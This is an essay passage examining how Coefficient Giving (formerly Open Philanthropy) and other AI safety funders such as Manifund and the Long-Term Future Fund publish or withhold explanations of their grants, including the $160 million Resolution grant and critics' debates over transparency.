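Coefficient Giving's public grant lists contain the vast majority of the grants each fund has ever made, according to its *Our Process for Publishing Grants*. New entries usually appear within a few months, although some wait for the grantee's own announcement and some combine several similar grants. Until mid-2025, staff wrote summary pages for most grants, and those pages are still online. For newer grants, Coefficient Giving commits in its *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* to publishing basic information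 that broadly outlines the purpose and rationale. Grantees usually see this text before publication only if they ask. GiveWell once spent months agreeing on pages with charities, but such a brief outline gives a grantee little to dispute.

The change also made AI safety grants harder to count. Coefficient Giving split its former capacity-building programme, which helped people enter and organise these fields, between its Navigating Transformative AI Fund and its Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund. The second fund also supports work on other dangers, so anyone who wants a complete list has to combine the two and decide which grants concern AI.

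The *EA Grants Database*, an independent website, uses a script to gather data from several funders. One user noticed that its Coefficient Giving entries stopped in September although a fund's own page showed newer grants, and the site's creator fixed the problem. A volunteer can rebuild a central list this way as long as the funder publishes the data, but can't recover reasons that the funder never published.

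### Larger sums and the Resolution grant

An outside estimate from 2026 put Coefficient Giving's public AI safety funding for 2025 at about $400 million, in 226 grants across the two funds. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of that work reported $351 million for technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025, up from $168 million in 2024. The $157 million in the chief executive's letter covers technical AI safety alone. The total for unpublished grants is unknown, and it can't be calculated by subtracting one of these figures from another because they cover different categories.

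Coefficient Giving was on track to commit more than $1 billion to the same work in 2026, and in August alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. It has also shortened its investigations. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. It took Coefficient Giving 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute.

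Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million to Resolution, a non-profit founded in June 2026 and led by Geoffrey Irving. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quoted Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". The grant is about eleven times as large as the four MIRI grants together. In its update on AI and biosecurity, Coefficient Giving gave the grant as an example of betting big from the start where it has "high conviction". It said the grant was meant to scale up rigorous research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

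Resolution gave more detail in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The base amount is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on Resolution's success in hiring and its need for computing power. The process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation, and Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only initial funder. Resolution plans to spend the money on mathematical theory, which AI systems will partly automate, and on experiments that don't involve training very large models. It argues that advanced AI may arrive within a few years and that AI systems have only recently become good enough to help with the theory.

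Coefficient Giving seems to have thought about what could go wrong, since the conditions protect about a third of the money if Resolution can't hire the people or use the computers it hopes to. There was also some earlier work to judge, because Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, reported that Timaeus, a research group it had supported since 2023, had merged with Resolution. But a grantee can't easily explain a funder's decision. Resolution can describe its plans, but it has no reason to publish the doubts of Coefficient Giving's staff, and it may not know what other uses they considered for the money. Resolution will also pass a small part of the grant on to other researchers, and the public will depend on it to explain those choices.

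The best defence of such brief explanations is that they save staff time, which Coefficient Giving describes as the main limit on what it can achieve. If staff can approve a $10 million grant in 12 days, spending several weeks on a public page might delay another grant of that size. This is a good reason not to write 4,200 words about each of 226 grants, but a much weaker reason for saying so little about the largest one. A page about a $160 million grant takes about as long to write as a page about a $500,000 grant, and many more people have an interest in reading about the larger grant. The 2016 rules would have allowed staff to write about Resolution at length and give the smaller grants a line each.

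## Calls for more openness, and the replies

Readers were asking Open Philanthropy for fuller explanations long before the Resolution grant. At first they argued with Karnofsky about whether openness was really so burdensome for him. Later critics worried more about the influence of a funder that gave away large sums with little written explanation.

### Evidence of harm

Vipul Naik complained that Karnofsky's 2017 essay on public discourse gave no examples of harm. He also thought Karnofsky was generalising from a single way of being open. He compared drawing broad lessons from GiveWell's long written pages to putting a few projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and judging from the response whether anyone should share code at all.

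Some kinds of openness require little writing. Naik's examples included publicly committing to a plan before carrying it out, as scientists do when they register a study in advance, and publishing records that other people can load into their own software. Open Philanthropy's grants database already provided such records, and another researcher had used it to summarise trends in the funder's giving.

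Karnofsky agreed with these points, and objected only that he had been describing his own experience, not making a universal claim. He added that the care needed to protect Open Philanthropy's reputation made each piece slow to write, so staff wrote less. This concern makes sense for an essay on AI risk, but hardly applies to a spreadsheet or to a sentence on whether MIRI had met the condition that Open Philanthropy set in 2016 for renewing its support.

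Naik's harshest charge was that Karnofsky wrote vaguely to make his posts hard to disagree with. Naik listed four recent posts that seemed vague, which had drawn 16 comments in total, and four specific ones, which had drawn 65. Karnofsky denied intending this and said his broader posts gave up precision for breadth and were meant to help readers find where they disagreed with him. Another reader doubted that the number of comments meant much, since flawed posts often attract more of them than solid ones. Eight posts picked by a critic can't settle the matter, but they raise the possibility that Karnofsky got little useful criticism from strangers partly because his posts made few claims specific enough to correct.

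Seven years later, Moskovitz described a real case of harm in the comments on Open Philanthropy's *An update from Good Ventures*. In 2019 his side had funded a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney. The grant was for unrelated work, and Moskovitz hadn't voted for Boudin, but he wrote that many people in the city reviled him and his colleagues for it. A public statement helped only a little. The harm came from people knowing about the grant, and it is hard to see how a fuller account of the reasons for it would have made the harm worse.

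### Benefits to other people

The readers who told Karnofsky in 2017 that Open Philanthropy had saved them work mentioned its short investigations of global catastrophic risks, its reports on biological risks and its notes of conversations with experts. One started with this material whenever a new subject came up, and warned that without it people would keep researching the same topics from scratch. Private networks could pass on some of the knowledge, but this would get harder as the community grew and would leave out capable people who didn't know whom to ask.

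These readers make a strong argument, especially because a funder's research becomes more valuable to others as its staff gain expertise. But none of them was praising a grant page. Their argument mostly supports publishing research on whole fields, so Karnofsky could accept all of it and still write one line about most grants.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants with money from many donors, explained some of its AI safety grants in a 2023 report. One reader, who mostly cared about more immediate problems, thanked the fund's staff for writing in layman's terms and thought the goodwill alone might justify the effort. This is only one comment, but it suggests that grant write-ups can show a sceptic what the money pays for, which research on a whole field can't do.

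Applicants also want to know why a funder turned them down. Muehlhauser, who had by then joined Open Philanthropy, wrote that he was encountering more and more misconceptions about what its staff did and didn't fund in AI, and why. He stressed that people can't tell from a refusal alone why it was made. This warning is useful because not every refusal is a judgment of someone's work, but people still have to guess the real reason, and some will guess wrong.

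### One paragraph for $14 million

In February 2024 Vasco Grilo, a donor who had mostly supported AI safety, measured how much Open Philanthropy wrote about its biggest grants. Grilo took the largest grant in each of 30 focus areas and counted the paragraphs on its page, treating a bulleted list as one paragraph and leaving out headings and routine lines such as the investigator's name. The grants averaged $14.2 million in 2022 dollars. Their pages averaged 2.5 paragraphs, and 23 of the 30 had only one.

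The other seven must have averaged more than seven paragraphs, so Open Philanthropy did write at some length about a few large grants. Paragraphs are a crude measure, since one can run to 30 words or 300 and may give no reasons. The count also takes one grant from each area and treats all the areas equally, so it is weak evidence about typical grants or about AI safety in particular. But it shows that Open Philanthropy usually did not write much about a grant even when it spent a lot of money on it.

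Grilo posted the figures on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to work out how to do the most good, and asked whether grants of $1 million or more should get longer pages. One reader, who had seen some of Open Philanthropy's internal analyses and thought they were pretty good, wanted all of them to be public but expected this to go badly. The reader predicted that someone would find factual errors any expert could have caught, and someone else would call the work irresponsible and demand to know why Open Philanthropy hadn't replied. Soon a third person would cite the affair as proof that the movement's leaders were incompetent.

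This reader thought such errors were normal, and that removing them all would take more effort than it was worth. If nobody could find a mistake in the published analyses, the staff were probably spending too long on them. The reader suggested that critics lower their expectations and treat an analysis like open-source software, which always has bugs that users can help to fix.

Others pointed out that GiveWell already publishes detailed spreadsheets, and that critics do criticise their details. GiveWell has revised its estimates many times in response to public feedback and has dropped whole programmes, yet it is still widely respected. One of these people contrasted this with Open Philanthropy's funding of Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford that became a conference venue. People had argued fiercely about that grant before Open Philanthropy published even a short summary, so saying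 little had not prevented criticism.

GiveWell is an encouraging but imperfect example for AI safety funders. It mostly recommends charities with measurable results, so a critic can often correct a number without insulting anybody. An honest analysis of an AI safety grant may depend on whether a particular researcher has good judgement, which is harder to discuss in public or correct with data.

A better answer was that Open Philanthropy could publish something longer than one paragraph but shorter than a full internal analysis. One reader argued that an error in a five-paragraph summary is more likely to matter than an error in a 30-page document, because the summary contains only the main facts and conclusions. If critics found a mistake there, Open Philanthropy would probably want to know. Another reader suggested publishing small pieces of analysis before each decision, while corrections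 could still change it. That could work for a large grant that takes months, but it would be difficult for one that staff approve within days.

Grilo also thought that Open Philanthropy could withstand some unfair criticism because its money came from a billionaire who largely agreed with its strategy, though this looked less certain four months later.

### The OpenAI grant and conflicts of interest

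When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million and got a seat on its board, some people thought the seat was cheap, because the grant was only about 3 percent of OpenAI's expected funding. Ben Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that the low price was the problem, because if OpenAI barely needed the money, it must have wanted something else. He thought it wanted Open Philanthropy's endorsement. He feared that people who came to AI safety a year later would see the grant and assume that OpenAI was a good place to put resources. If the other safety groups that Open Philanthropy funded also kept quiet about OpenAI's faults, they would take that silence for agreement.

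Several commenters thought Hoffman was too quick to see a social manoeuvre. One suggested two other explanations, stressing that both were invented. Perhaps OpenAI wanted Karnofsky's advice anyway and charged for the seat so that it could refuse other organisations more easily, or perhaps nobody else in AI safety could have used $30 million. OpenAI's backers had also only pledged their billion dollars, so the grant might have been a larger share of the cash it had.

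Hoffman rejected the idea that Open Philanthropy had run out of places to put its money, because it had written on its grant page that the case for the grant depended on the partnership. He objected that if the money did matter to OpenAI, it would help expand an organisation he believed was increasing the risk from AI. He also noted that most of the friendly explanations required Open Philanthropy to have misled the public, and that people were "astonishingly willing" to attribute secret, often incompatible, plans to it.

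Hoffman couldn't know what OpenAI wanted from the deal, and his explanation was partly speculation too. But he could check it and other people's explanations against the published reasons. Nobody can do this when a page gives only the purpose of a grant, so the grant's defenders and critics can both invent motives that suit their views.

The family and household ties disclosed on the OpenAI page came up in a later debate on the Effective Altruism Forum. One commenter noted that Dario and Daniela Amodei became vice-presidents at OpenAI after the grant and then left to co-found Anthropic, and that Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first large funding round. The commenter also wrote that Open Philanthropy, unlike some other foundations, did not require staff with a conflict of interest to withdraw from the decision. Another replied that the investment hadn't gone through Open Philanthropy, so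 calling it a conflict was a stretch.

The debate also gave some support to the privacy argument for no longer publishing such ties. When someone brought up another relationship, a commenter asked them to delete the comment because the people involved hadn't agreed to a public discussion. Without saying who is dating whom, a funder could still write that an investigator had a close personal tie to the grantee and that somebody else made the final decision. In a small field, people might still work out who was involved, but other donors would know to look more carefully.

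### What the main donor will not fund

In June 2024 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would leave a few areas that made up less than 5 percent of its annual giving, and that by default Good Ventures would not expand into new ones soon. Open Philanthropy named one possible new area that Good Ventures didn't plan to fund, research on whether digital minds could deserve moral concern, but gave no full list. Readers tried to compile one in the comments, and added wild animals and invertebrates such as farmed shrimp.

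Oliver Habryka argued that Good Ventures' new limits were really a blacklist of certain methods, communities and conclusions. He runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong. Lightcone worked on AI safety, which Good Ventures still supported, yet it apparently no longer qualified for a grant. Habryka therefore had a personal stake in the argument, but also some first-hand knowledge of how the limits worked.

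Moskovitz disagreed that the decision was mainly about public relations. He said that each grant also used up energy, attention and political influence, which he had less of than money, and that he felt responsible for grantees he couldn't get to know. He largely accepted that the exclusions were broad, explaining that more selective attempts hadn't worked. But he refused to go through specific decisions, and wrote that he would choose to be "less legible" because people in effective altruism tended to use any extra information to reopen the argument.

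Habryka made his case at greater length the following April in Aceso Under Glass' podcast episode *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025). He claimed that Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation in 2023 or early 2024, and that this severely limited what Open Philanthropy could fund. A project had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation, he said, because the staff didn't have enough contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts warned that the episode was one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record an episode of its own but sent a written response, which the hosts read at the end.

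In the comments on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, one reader objected that Habryka's account reduced Moskovitz's reasons to vanity, though Moskovitz had repeatedly said that reputation was only part of them. Another thought Moskovitz had complained about particular misreadings but confirmed the broad picture. Both seem partly right. Moskovitz did give other reasons, but several, such as stress and the effort of defending grants, are hard to separate from what other people think of him.

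Karnofsky argued in 2016 that Open Philanthropy could explain less in public because its donors could question its staff in private. But Moskovitz wrote in 2024 that he didn't have time to evaluate the disputed grants himself and didn't sufficiently trust Open Philanthropy's judgement on them. Private explanation had evidently not worked as well as Karnofsky hoped, at least for the more unusual grants.

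Unpublished exclusions also change how outsiders should read the grant lists. One commenter on the Good Ventures announcement knew people who treated Open Philanthropy's budget split as a conclusion about what mattered most, and copied it. If an area is missing because Moskovitz, the main donor, doesn't want to defend it, these people are copying his limits without knowing it. A public list of exclusions would fix much of this and take very little time to write. People surely would have argued about where the borders lay, as Moskovitz expected, but they also argued about this for days without a list.

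The limits have since loosened. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures would again consider work on digital minds and a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy. Habryka later started Lightcone Commons, a platform where several funders choose projects together. Moskovitz is one of the funders of its first round, according to Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds* (2026). Habryka had been one of Open Philanthropy's harshest public critics, so critics may have somewhat less to fear than Karnofsky suggested in 2018, though most are less well known than Habryka.

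### Cheaper ways to explain grants

On Manifund, applicants do most of the writing. They post their applications publicly, and the people who fund them usually add a few paragraphs of comment. Manifund's founder, Austin Chen, told Grilo that an application contains about 70 percent of what the grantmaker knows, and guessed that at least 80 percent of applications within effective altruism could be public. Publishing applications takes very little work and shows what a project is for. But applicants write to get money, so the 30 percent they leave out probably includes most of the doubts about the project.

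Manifund also publishes a dashboard of every grant in its "regrants" programme, which gives individuals a budget to spend on projects they choose. In 2026 it asked the AI model Claude to rank these grants in hindsight. The best known was the $143,000 that helped to start Timaeus, now part of Resolution. Manifund treated this grant like a start-up investment and calculated that its stake had grown to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it had spent on the whole programme. That figure depends on how much Coefficient Giving was willing to pay for Resolution. Manifund was also raising money at the time and had a reason to pick out its successes, but sceptical donors can look up the other grants on the dashboard.

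The Long-Term Future Fund struggled to explain its grants as it grew. It made 34 grants in 2020 and 263 in the year to March 2023, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*. Even in an earlier round, Habryka, then one of its managers, published a list with only short explanations because the team had run out of time for its usual detail.

Grilo found that the median grant description in the EA Funds database was 15 words long. EA Funds housed the Long-Term Future Fund and three others. Linch Zhang, who worked at EA Funds, replied that it had about two full-time employees, and that explaining every grant properly could mean writing 500 to 1,000 pages a year. Zhang asked which other work Grilo would want dropped, and wondered whether the fund attracted more criticism than other funders because it published more. That would fit the prediction that people would punish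 Open Philanthropy for sharing its analyses.

Another participant in the debate suggested full write-ups for a random tenth of the grants, chosen only after the staff had made their decisions. Grilo thought this would be more than half as valuable as writing about all of them, and pointed out that the fund had already published one set of write-ups of randomly chosen grants. The method suits what Karnofsky called spot-checking, because the staff can't know in advance which decisions they will have to defend. If a fund made 200 grants and 20 of them rested on poor reasoning, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of the poorly reasoned grants about 90% of the time. Grilo wanted larger grants to have a higher chance of selection, which would make a grant the size of Resolution's very likely to be chosen.

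Privacy was a smaller obstacle to publishing explanations of grants than staff time. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported that the Long-Term Future Fund recommended $13.0 million in grants between January 2022 and April 2023, including $1.41 million for 52 grantees who asked it not to publish a report on them. In *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations*, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues reported that 13 grantees asked for no public report and 25 asked for anonymity over the next 11 months. Most grantees apparently didn't object to a brief public description, though some might have objected to a frank one.

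The fund seems never to have published another of these reports. Zhang wrote on the fund's Manifund page, *Long-Term Future Fund*, that there was "nothing more recent" but hoped to change that soon. The managers closed the fund in August 2026, citing reasons other than its reporting, including the growing number of other funders and the legal difficulty of unusual grants.

Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has promised to be "transparent by default". According to Lundin (2026), in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, it plans to list public grants in a database and publish quarterly reports, with private grants included only in the totals. The reports will also give the reasons for a representative selection of grants. If the staff pick these grants, readers will learn less from them than from a random selection. The fund has a full-time head and is hiring a second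 grantmaker, so it should have more time for writing than Zhang did. Its first report is due by the end of 2026.

Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, has been more private. It has written a report on the first grants from its *Frontier AI Fund*, but offers the report only to potential donors looking to give more than $100,000.
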